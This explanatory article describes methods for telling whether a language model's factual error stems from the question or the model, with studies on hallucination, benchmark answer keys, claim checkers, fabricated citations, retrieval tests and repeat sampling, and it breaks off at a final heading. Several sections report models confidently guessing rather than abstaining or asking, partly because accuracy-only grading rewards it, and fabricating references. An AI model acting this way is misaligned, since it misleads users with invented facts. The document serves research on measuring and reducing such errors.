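# How to tell whether an AI's factual error comes from the question or from the model

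## What does it mean for a wrong answer to come from the question or from the model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. People use these models to look up facts, and some of the replies are wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses the word *hallucination* for plausible but false statements generated by a model. Other researchers define it differently. In its broad sense, the word covers any fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported.

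A wrong answer may come from the model or from the prompt, which is everything the model receives before it answers: the user's question, any instructions, earlier conversation and supplied documents. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* divides hallucinations this way, into those that come from badly structured, incomplete or misleading prompts and those that come from a model's architecture, training data or way of generating text. A user can fix a question in seconds, while a gap in the model requires more training or an outside source.

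The question "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?", an example from *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026), shows why it is hard to tell whether an error comes from the question or from the model. Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in Disney's 1967 animated film, and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 remake. If the user means the 1967 film, "Scarlett Johansson" is wrong for that user, though it correctly answers a reasonable reading of the question. "Idris Elba" is wrong on every reading, because Elba voiced the tiger in the 2016 film and never voiced the snake. The missing year explains the first error but does little to explain the second. Sorting answers this way requires the full list of versions, because a name outside the two famous ones may still be right. For example, Terrence Scammell voiced the snake in the English dub of a 1989 Japanese series.

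### How a model turns a prompt into an answer

The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From these it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (or simply takes the most probable one, if the operator has chosen that setting), adds it to the text and repeats the computation, until it draws a token that marks the end. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, accordingly describe a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

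p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

To use invented numbers, a model might respond to the snake question by giving "Scarlett" a probability of 0.50 and "Sterling" 0.45, with the rest spread over other names. Half of all runs would then begin with "Scarlett". If the question included "1967", the same model might give "Sterling" 0.95. The wording and the model's training both affect the answer through these probabilities, so nobody can tell the cause of an error from a single reply.

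No step in the loop compares the sentence with the world. A true statement and a false one come out of the same draws, and whether the likeliest continuation is also true depends on how training shaped the probabilities. In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none. Their proof ties writing to an easier task, sorting statements into valid and erroneous. Take a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors, and let the model classify as valid any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then

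err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, err_iiv is the share of the test set that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining tends to make δ small. What remains says that a model errs in writing about twice as often as it errs in sorting, or more.

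Models seldom get a fact wrong if it follows a pattern, as spelling does, or recurs constantly in the training text, as capital cities do. A private person's birthday follows no pattern and may occur only once, in an obituary, so a model can learn what birthdays look like without learning that person's. The result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

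The bound applies to models straight out of pretraining, but not to a model that always replies "I don't know". Later training could in principle teach models to give that reply, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Developers use these scores to choose data, methods and models, and so they train models to guess.

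The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds measurements. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. The researchers also had four frontier models answer each question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. Errors fell for all four, but so did accuracy (for Gemini 3 Pro, from 71% to 61%). These results establish that accuracy scores penalize caution, but the experiment does not isolate how much of today's guessing comes from training on such scores.

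The same scoring gives no credit to a reply that asks for more context, so it affects how models answer faulty questions as well as hard ones. When Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek "What does PGGB stand for?", each gave a different wrong expansion, and none asked where the user had seen the abbreviation.

### What can be wrong with a question, and with a model

An ambiguous question has two or more reasonable readings with different correct answers. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who is Ben Stone?", a name that several unrelated characters share. An underspecified question leaves out a detail that its answer depends on, such as the year in "Who was the president?" A false premise is an untrue assumption built into the question. One test prompt in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) requests a description of a printer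 from "JetPrintIMIO", a brand that does not exist. Leading phrasing pushes the model towards a particular answer, as in "It was Scarlett Johansson in the 1967 film, wasn't it?"

Ambiguity and missing detail overlap, and researchers divide them differently. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls a request ambiguous when it is unclear which problem the user is posing, and underspecified when the problem is clear but information about the case is missing, such as a patient's symptoms. Su and Cardie count a missing year as one type of ambiguity. The snake question fits both descriptions because the missing year creates the two readings. When tracing an error, the label matters less than whether the omission changes the correct answer.

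The simplest error that comes from the model concerns a fact it never learned. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if known, and in three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. A recall failure is an error about a fact that the model can state under other conditions. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has a similar category. Its example is a list of pre-trained language models that includes BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF, but TF-IDF is a formula for weighting words. A learned falsehood is a common human error that the model absorbed from its training text, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains. Bang and colleagues would not call this a hallucination, because they reserve the word for output that conflicts with the training data or the prompt.

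The last fault is an unlucky sample. A model may assign "Sterling Holloway" a probability of 0.9 on a clear question and still give a different answer one time in ten. But answers that change between samples do not prove bad luck. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it returned "2" or "3" each time, when the correct number is one. They attribute such errors to the fact that models process tokens rather than letters, a weakness that resampling does not fix.

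These faults can produce the same error. A wrong date looks the same whether the model never learned the right one or failed to retrieve it. Xu and colleagues trained a model on about 90,000 artificial examples to identify the type of error in a text. On factual recall errors, its F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) was only 35.9 out of 100, and it often mistook the false statement for a true one.

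### Cause as a comparison

A reply alone shows little about what caused an error in it, so a workable definition of cause has to rest on a comparison. A tester rewrites the question to state the user's meaning fully and neutrally, gives both wordings to the same model several times under the same settings, and grades every answer against that meaning. The original wording caused the error to the extent that the error goes away with the rewrite, and any error that remains comes from the model.

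Tang and colleagues require a rewritten question to have exactly one correct answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" is clear but fails the second condition because it asks about a different character. The rewrite must also avoid giving the answer away. Adding that the actor also voiced Disney's Winnie the Pooh would help a model find Holloway, so we would learn little from the improvement about whether the missing year caused the error.

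Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the user means the 1967 film and that 100 runs of the original question produce Holloway 40 times, Johansson 50 times and Elba 10 times. With the year added, 100 runs produce Holloway 92 times and Elba 8 times. The error rate has dropped from 60% to 8%, so the wording accounts for 52 points and the model for 8. It is normal for the comparison to find that both contributed, and this doesn't mean it has failed.

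The comparison shows what an error depends on, but assigning fault also requires judging whether a competent reader would have found the original question unclear. If the model has information only about the 2016 film, it may answer "Johansson" to the vague question and give another wrong name when the user specifies 1967. The error persists after the rewording, which points to the model, but the original question was still defective. In another case, the original question is clear, and a trivial rewording happens to fix the error. The error depended on the wording, but the question is not at fault because it had only one reasonable reading.

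Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, ran such a comparison in the opposite direction. They started with complete research questions and made them less specific by removing details such as the period or place, or by replacing technical terms with vague ones. They gave both versions to three research agents, which are models that search for documents and write long reports, and a judge model scored every report against the complete question. Removing or blurring even one detail often lowered the scores substantially, but citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims attached to them, did not change significantly. The agents had made the Johansson error on a larger scale, answering something other than what the user meant. Citation precision ignores claims without a citation, so vague questions could still lead to more invention of the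 Elba kind.

### When the model guesses instead of asking

When a question leaves out a detail, the model can ask which film the user means, or name both films and both actors. If it silently picks one film and is wrong, the user's omission and the model's guess were both necessary for the error. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* that users assume the model shares context it lacks, and that training that rewards direct answers discourages the model from asking.

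Models guess far more often than they ask for clarification. Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant lacked critical information, and that the models they tested asked a clarifying question in fewer than 11% of such cases. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 5.1% of the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions for which annotators have written out the different readings.

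It would be unfair to blame a model for this if it couldn't detect the problem. Su and Cardie tested whether models can, using 1,000 AmbigQA questions and ten models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 generation. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. But they nearly always answered when simply given the same questions to answer, and even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The recognition figures somewhat overstate how well the models detect ambiguity, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous.

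Training can change the behaviour, which is a better reason for assigning the model some of the fault. Zhang and colleagues first simply instructed Qwen3.5-27B to ask questions. It then asked about 38.4% of queries with an unclear goal, up from 1.6%, but also about 42.8% of complete queries. After training that rewarded useful questions, it asked about 88.4% of the unclear queries and 5.2% of the complete ones. A program played the user in these tests and cooperated whenever the model asked about the right thing, so real conversations would probably go less smoothly.

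Tang and colleagues use the snake question to show a limit to this shared fault. A model with information about both films can detect that naming one actor means choosing one film. If it has information only about the 2016 film, it has no second answer to offer, and its reply of "Scarlett Johansson" reflects a gap in what it learned more than a failure to ask which film was meant.

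## Is the answer wrong, and what do sources say about why?

Comparing a model's answers to a question and its rewrite works only if the tester can tell right answers from wrong ones. Testers usually grade against a reference answer, which can be out of date, mistaken or correct for only one reading of the question. A correct answer can then be marked wrong, leaving testers to look for the cause of an error that the model never made. A diagnosis therefore starts by confirming that the answer is wrong.

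### Is the reference answer right?

Most of the evidence on reference answers comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with an answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes three faults: an ambiguous question whose key lists only one of the valid answers, an incorrect key, and a grading program that rejects a correct answer because of its format, such as "4.00" where the key has "4". Developers seldom revisit a key after release. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced some errors to labels that developers had copied unchanged from older datasets.

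Benchmark questions and their reference answers both need repair. Before releasing *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on the Islamic scholarly tradition, its developers reworded 82 questions and clarified, completed or corrected 78 reference answers. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, describes an audit in which three frontier models reviewed suspect benchmark questions and their reference answers. For about half of the questions the developers removed, at least two of the models flagged the reference answer as incorrect. Incorrect reference answers make up a much smaller share of a whole benchmark. In ArabicMMLU, for example, they limit the achievable score to about 96%.

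Answer keys can also be incomplete. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) used two judge models to review facts that GPT-4.1 had extracted from documents and that the benchmark's labels marked wrong. By the judges' estimate, 15.8% of these facts were supported by the documents but missing from the annotators' list. No person checked the judges' verdicts.

When several models agree on an answer that contradicts the answer key, that is a good reason to look up the answer, but in one test on cybersecurity benchmarks the models were usually sharing a mistake. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged every question on which at least half of the models chose the same answer against the key. An automated verifier checked 998 of the flagged keys and found 23.8% of them wrong and 65.4% right. It could not settle most of the rest.

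A scorer that is too strict marks some correct answers wrong, even when the answer key is correct. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) examined short answers to questions about images. On the benchmark ST-VQA, a judge that compared meanings accepted 28–48% of the answers that the official scorer had marked wrong, depending on the model. On one set of chart questions, it accepted only 0–4%. The judge was given only text, not the images, so it may have accepted some wrong answers.

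The answer-key fault that matters most for telling question errors from model errors is accepting only one reading of an ambiguous question. Two annotators for *VersionRAG* (2025), which tests models on documents that exist in several versions, checked 120 reference answers. One of those answers was correct for only a single version, although the question didn't specify a version. An answer key that lists only Sterling Holloway for the snake question has the same fault, because "Scarlett Johansson" is then marked wrong even though the user never gave a year.

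### Checking an answer claim by claim

A tester can look up a one-name answer in a cast list. Longer replies mix true and false statements, so the tester has to split them. Suppose a model answers the snake question with "Sterling Holloway voiced him in the 2016 film. He was also the voice of Winnie the Pooh." Checking this reply takes four steps:

1. Split it into single claims, one about the snake and one about Winnie the Pooh.
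2. Make each claim stand alone, so that "him" becomes "the snake in The Jungle Book" and "he" becomes "Sterling Holloway".
3. Search for evidence on each claim.
4. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or not found.

*EvoTrustRAG* (2026) defines a claim as "supported" if the documents entail it, including its names, values and dates, and "contradicted" if they directly support something incompatible with it. If they do neither, the label is "not enough information". In the example, Holloway's filmography supports the claim about Winnie the Pooh, and the 2016 cast list contradicts the claim about the snake.

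Min and colleagues popularised this method in 2023 with FActScore, which splits biographies into short facts and reports the share that a knowledge source supports. Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE in 2024, which runs up to five rounds of Google searches for each fact, according to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026). VeriScore, also from 2024, skips opinions and other statements that evidence can't settle.

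Splitting an answer into very small claims can remove details that they depend on. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding the overseas departments. Shortening it to "France has a population of 64.5 million" drops the year and the territory, but if the sentence is checked whole, a wrong year makes all of it count as false. TriQua stores a core statement with separate qualifiers, such as the date, and its verifier marks which part is wrong. For the reply about Holloway, it could accept that he voiced the snake and reject only the year. This helps with diagnosis because a wrong date on a true statement suggests that the model has mixed up two versions. As an overall score, TriQua is only slightly better than its predecessors. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, its scores differed from the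 human scores by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for VeriScore.

These checkers make many mistakes of their own. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, measured how often a checker passes a claim as supported when human annotators had found it unsupported. They ran older checkers and their own, EAVer, on the same 6,954 claims:

| Checker | Unsupported claims passed as supported | Searches per reply |
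|---|---|---|
| SAFE (2024) | 65.6% | 106.9 |
| VeriScore (2024) | 50.3% | 19.2 |
| FActScore (2023) | 47.4% | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 42.1% | 0 |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | 36.3% | 15.6 |
| EAVer (2026) | 35.9% | 3.1 |

Even the best checker accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8 did surprisingly well without looking anything up, but on a second test set it accepted 68.8% of unsupported claims, more than any of the checkers that searched. So asking a model whether an answer is true is a poor substitute for finding a source.

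Checkers also reject true claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, had two people label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. These figures imply that it accepted roughly one in twenty unsupported claims, while Zheng and colleagues found that it accepted half. The two teams used different texts and labels, and the gap suggests that an error rate measured on one kind of text is a poor guide to the rate on another.

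The choice of evidence matters just as much. VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one if its search finds no support. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the relevant person's Wikipedia article, the article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Evidence can also become outdated, which is why *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaced the copy of Wikipedia that comes with FActScore.

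### What the labels say about the cause

"Not found" is much weaker evidence of an error than "contradicted", because the checker may have looked in the wrong place. For example, someone who checked only articles about the two Disney films would find no support for Terrence Scammell, the voice actor from the dubbed Japanese series.

To find the cause of an error, the tester has to look for evidence on every reasonable reading of the question. In the snake example, the 2016 cast list supports "Scarlett Johansson", which suggests that the error came from the question's missing year. No version's cast list supports "Idris Elba", so that error probably came from the model.

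A model's answer can fit another reading of the question by accident, especially when there are many readings, so a match doesn't prove that the question caused the error. An answer that is false on every reading shows that the model generated a falsehood, but a false premise or misleading document in the prompt may have contributed to it.

The second step of claim checking, making a claim stand alone, can hide the ambiguity the tester is looking for. Take the claim "Scarlett Johansson voiced the snake in The Jungle Book". If the checker adds "in 1967", the evidence contradicts the claim and the answer looks like an invention. If the checker adds nothing, the evidence supports the claim, and the checker misses that the user got the wrong actor. Writing one claim for each reading is safer. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) instructs its claim extractor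 to stop when a sentence cannot stand alone, which hints that a detail is missing.

Zheng and colleagues give a real example, the claim "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a search returns both years. Whether a checker labels the claim "supported" or "contradicted" would mostly depend on whether they take "won" to refer to the year he received the prize or the year the prize was for.

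A claim can also be true without answering the question. The sentence about Winnie the Pooh raises the factuality score of a reply that gets the snake question wrong. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore gives credit for irrelevant claims. After they removed these claims, the share of supported claims fell by 4–7 percentage points on biographies and by 11–15 points on more general requests. The tester therefore has to judge separately whether a reply is true and whether it answers the question.

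### Checking references

References need their own checks because the cited work may not exist, the citation may get its details wrong, or the work may not say what the model claims.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested the first two. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, replaced one reference in each with a placeholder, and asked 26 models to supply the missing reference in full. The models, from eight developers, could not search the web. The researchers then looked up every title in four bibliographic indexes and reviewed possible matches by hand. The 24,518 responses fell into four groups:

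| Result | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| No index listed a paper with this title | 55.4% |
| Real paper with a working identifier | 30.9% |
| Real paper, but no identifier led to it | 12.0% |
| The model declined | 1.7% |

Even when models cited a real paper, they often got its details wrong. Among the references with a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. In the incorrect lists, models typically gave the correct first author and invented the others. Only 14.9% of all responses were right in every field. The five models released in 2026 did better, with 31.8% fully correct and 35.3% fabricated. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of the time.

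The requests were clear, which suggests that most of these errors came from the models. But 50 of the 69 references the researchers removed were fabrications that had appeared in the published literature. A suitable paper for those passages may never have existed, so those requests were partly faulty. A model could still avoid fabricating by declining or naming any real paper, since the researchers did not test whether the paper fitted the passage.

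Fabrication also depends on the topic. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on three mental disorders, with at least 20 citations each. The researchers could not trace 35 of the resulting 176 citations to any publication, and 64 of the other 141 contained errors. In total, 56% were faulty, which is less than the "nearly two-thirds" in the study's abstract. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its citations on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. The prompts differed only in the name of the disorder, so the gap probably reflects how little GPT-4o had learned about the less studied conditions.

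Asking for 20 citations may have contributed to the fabrications. Researchers have run only about a dozen trials of digital treatments for binge eating disorder, and GPT-4o fabricated 11 of the 24 citations in its review of that subject. But even fewer trials exist for body dysmorphic disorder, and there GPT-4o fabricated only 4 of 17. The study cannot show how much the request for 20 citations mattered, because GPT-4o wrote only one review for each combination.

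In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models to list references in four academic fields. When the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work, 74.1% of the references matched no database record closely enough, compared with 55.0% when it asked for "seminal and foundational" work. Naser also posed the same topics without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 replies contained a citation. Naser's inference from this that the prompt induces the fabrications is too strong, because a model that cites nothing can't invent a reference, and there is nothing wrong with a clear request for sources. The gap between "recent" and "seminal" is better evidence that the prompt matters, though the gap is probably because models have seen less text about recent papers.

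A reference that fails to match may still be real. By Naser's classification, 58.3% of the unmatched references were probably real works that fell just short of the threshold. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced, but İlter's program had garbled many of the identifiers when reading them from PDF files. When İlter took the reference lists from the papers' source files instead, only 13 of 9,012 references, or 0.14%, were fabricated. This rate is for published papers, so it doesn't conflict with the much higher rates in raw model output.

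Fabricated references can also pass a lookup. Nine of İlter's 13 cases combined parts of real works. One gave the correct preprint identifier of a real paper, Self-Refine, with invented authors and an altered title. Anyone who checked only the identifier would have accepted it. Automated checkers also flag real references as fabricated. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the machine-learning conference ICLR used an automated checker to screen its 2026 submissions and reported a significant rate of false alarms.

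Far less evidence exists on whether cited works say what models claim. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that papers from 2025 contain at least 146,932 references to works that do not exist. It describes real works cited for claims they do not make as more common and harder to detect. Aljamaan (2024) offers a rough comparison, finding that 61.6% of the references six chatbots gave for medical prompts were not relevant to the prompt's keywords, while 33.8% had faulty titles. Matching keywords is a much easier standard than supporting a claim, which someone has to check by reading the cited passage.

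### Asking with and without a source

The supplied-source test helps to show what the model was missing. The tester asks the same question with no document, then with documents from a search program (retrieval), and then with a passage known to contain the answer. Different combinations of right and wrong answers suggest different causes:

| No document | Retrieved documents | Passage with the answer | Likely explanation |
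|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The model lacked the fact or failed to recall it, and retrieval supplied it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Retrieval missed the fact, or the model overlooked it among other text |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The retrieved documents misled the model |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model misused the passage, or the question or reference answer is faulty |

Each condition needs several runs, since one right answer may be luck. The tester should also save the retrieved documents, because a small change in wording can bring back different ones.

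If the model fails when given retrieved documents, the tester needs to know whether the documents contained enough information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it allows a plausible answer to the question. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. A judge can therefore assess sufficiency without a reference answer, but a document that contains a false answer also counts as sufficient.

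Joren and colleagues collected 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts and labelled them by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, after seeing one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels. The context was sufficient in 54.8% of the pairs. The researchers then had models answer the questions:

| Model | Sufficient context: right / declined / wrong | Insufficient context: right / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
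| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% / 3.2% / 25.4% | 9.6% / 55.8% / 34.6% |

An error made with sufficient context suggests that the model misused that context and that better retrieval would not fix the error. If the context was insufficient, retrieval failed first, and the model then guessed when it could have declined to answer. Errors from any model can be sorted this way, but the percentages come from a small sample (14.3% is nine questions) and from models released in 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

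Some answers that counted as wrong despite sufficient context agreed with the document but conflicted with the reference answer. In many other cases, Joren and colleagues could not determine the source of the error. On three larger question sets, the strongest models were right 35–62% of the time even with insufficient context. Some of these right answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In others, the model recalled the answer or a missing step from its training, or guessed the intended reading of an ambiguous question. A right answer after retrieval therefore doesn't prove that the documents supplied it, which is why the test includes a run without documents.

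Retrieval can also turn a refusal into an error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may make a model more confident, even if the text doesn't contain the answer.

The passage must be chosen more carefully when the question is ambiguous. If the tester adds the 1967 cast list to the snake question, the passage supplies both the actor's name and the missing year. An answer of "Sterling Holloway" then shows that the model can read a cast list, but not whether it had lacked the name or the year. Supplying the cast lists of both films gives the model the facts without settling which film the user meant. If the model now names both actors, it probably gave only one before because it lacked or failed to recall the other. If it still picks one film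 without comment, missing knowledge can't be the reason, because both names are in the passage.

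## Does the same question produce the same error again?

Language models generate their answers partly at random, so a single wrong answer may be due to chance. Repeat sampling means asking the same question several times, each in a new conversation, and counting how often the error comes back. Any test that changes something, such as the wording or the supplied documents, needs this count as its baseline.

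Suppose a model gets the snake question wrong half of the time, and a tester tries a rewording that doesn't change that rate. If the tester asks each version once, there is a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that the original gets a wrong answer and the rewording a right one. The tester would then credit the rewording with fixing an error that went away by chance.

### How many repeats are enough?

Thirteen runs are enough to judge whether a model's error rate on one question is closer to 10% or to 50%. The tester settles on 50% if four or more of the 13 answers are wrong, and on 10% otherwise. With this rule, the tester will be wrong 3.4% of the time if the true rate is 10%, and 4.6% of the time if it is 50%. Three runs are too few. Even the best rule for three runs, which is to settle on 50% after any error, would be wrong 27% of the time if the true rate is 10%.

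Comparing two wordings takes more runs, because the tester has to estimate both error rates. A standard formula gives the number of runs for each wording:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p̄ is their average. With the constants 1.96 and 0.84, the tester has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of seeing one where none exists.

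| Error rates of the two wordings | Runs of each wording |
|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | 20 |
| 30% and 10% | 62 |
| 20% and 10% | 199 |

The formula is approximate and gives slightly too few runs for small samples, so 25 would be safer than 20 in the first row. All these runs concern a single question. Testing whether missing years cause errors in general would take many different questions.

### What to keep the same between runs

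If anything else changes between two sets of runs, the tester can't tell which change affected the error rate. Six things need to stay fixed:

- **Model version.** A company may update a model without changing the name that users see.
- **Temperature.** This setting controls how random the draws are.
- **System instructions.** The operator of a chatbot usually puts hidden text before the user's question, such as an order to answer briefly.
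- **Conversation history.** An earlier message about the 1967 film would supply the missing year.
- **Memory.** Some chatbots carry details from a user's old conversations into new ones, which can also supply the year, and the user may not notice.
- **Web search.** The same search can return different pages on different days.

The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the earlier invented example, the model gave "Scarlett" a probability of 0.50 and "Sterling" 0.45. These stay the same at a temperature of 1 and become about 0.55 and 0.45 at a temperature of 0.5. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so every answer would begin with "Scarlett". Twenty identical answers at temperature zero would therefore not show that the model was almost evenly split. Repeating the question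 is much more informative at a higher temperature, ideally the one at which the user got the error.

### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where in theory the answer should always be the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test in which researchers gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

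The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the steps. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the program adds numbers. The model's probabilities can therefore vary slightly with how busy the server is. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the computation gives identical results whenever the batch is identical, so the variation does not come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought.

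*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that answers also change with the number and type of graphics processors. The effect is strongest in reasoning models because they write out long chains of steps before answering, which gives a small early difference more text in which to grow.

People who run a model themselves can remove this variation. When Thinking Machines Lab made the program add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a program for running language models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. The mode also lets testers set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws,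 so that runs are repeatable at higher temperatures too. Users of commercial chatbots usually don't have this control and have to ask the question repeatedly instead.

### Semantic entropy

Both statements about Feynman's birthplace are true, since Queens is part of New York City. Counting different texts therefore exaggerates how much a model's answers disagree. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers differ in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it into a widely used test for errors. It has three steps:

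1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, given the question. "Sterling Holloway" and "It was Sterling Holloway" would form one group. A second language model makes these judgments.
3. Find each group's share of the answers, p, and compute −Σ p log p, which means multiplying each share by its logarithm, adding up the results and reversing the sign.

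Suppose that ten answers to the snake question fall into groups of six ("Scarlett Johansson"), three ("Sterling Holloway") and one ("Idris Elba"). With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with different meanings would score ln 10, or about 2.30. The score doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If six answers had been "Sterling Holloway" and three "Scarlett Johansson", the score would still be 0.90.

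This version only counts answers, so it works with any chatbot. Another version weights each group of answers by the probabilities the model gave them. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well.

The grouping step can separate answers that are consistent with each other. When the researchers asked a Llama 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". Because the full date implies the year but not vice versa, the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely error. It would probably also separate "Queens, New York" from "New York City".

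Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure for what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D, although the instructions were identical.

They tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, using AUROC to measure how well it picked out wrong answers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while ordinary entropy, which treats every different phrasing as a different answer, averaged 0.691.

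### Repeat sampling for long answers

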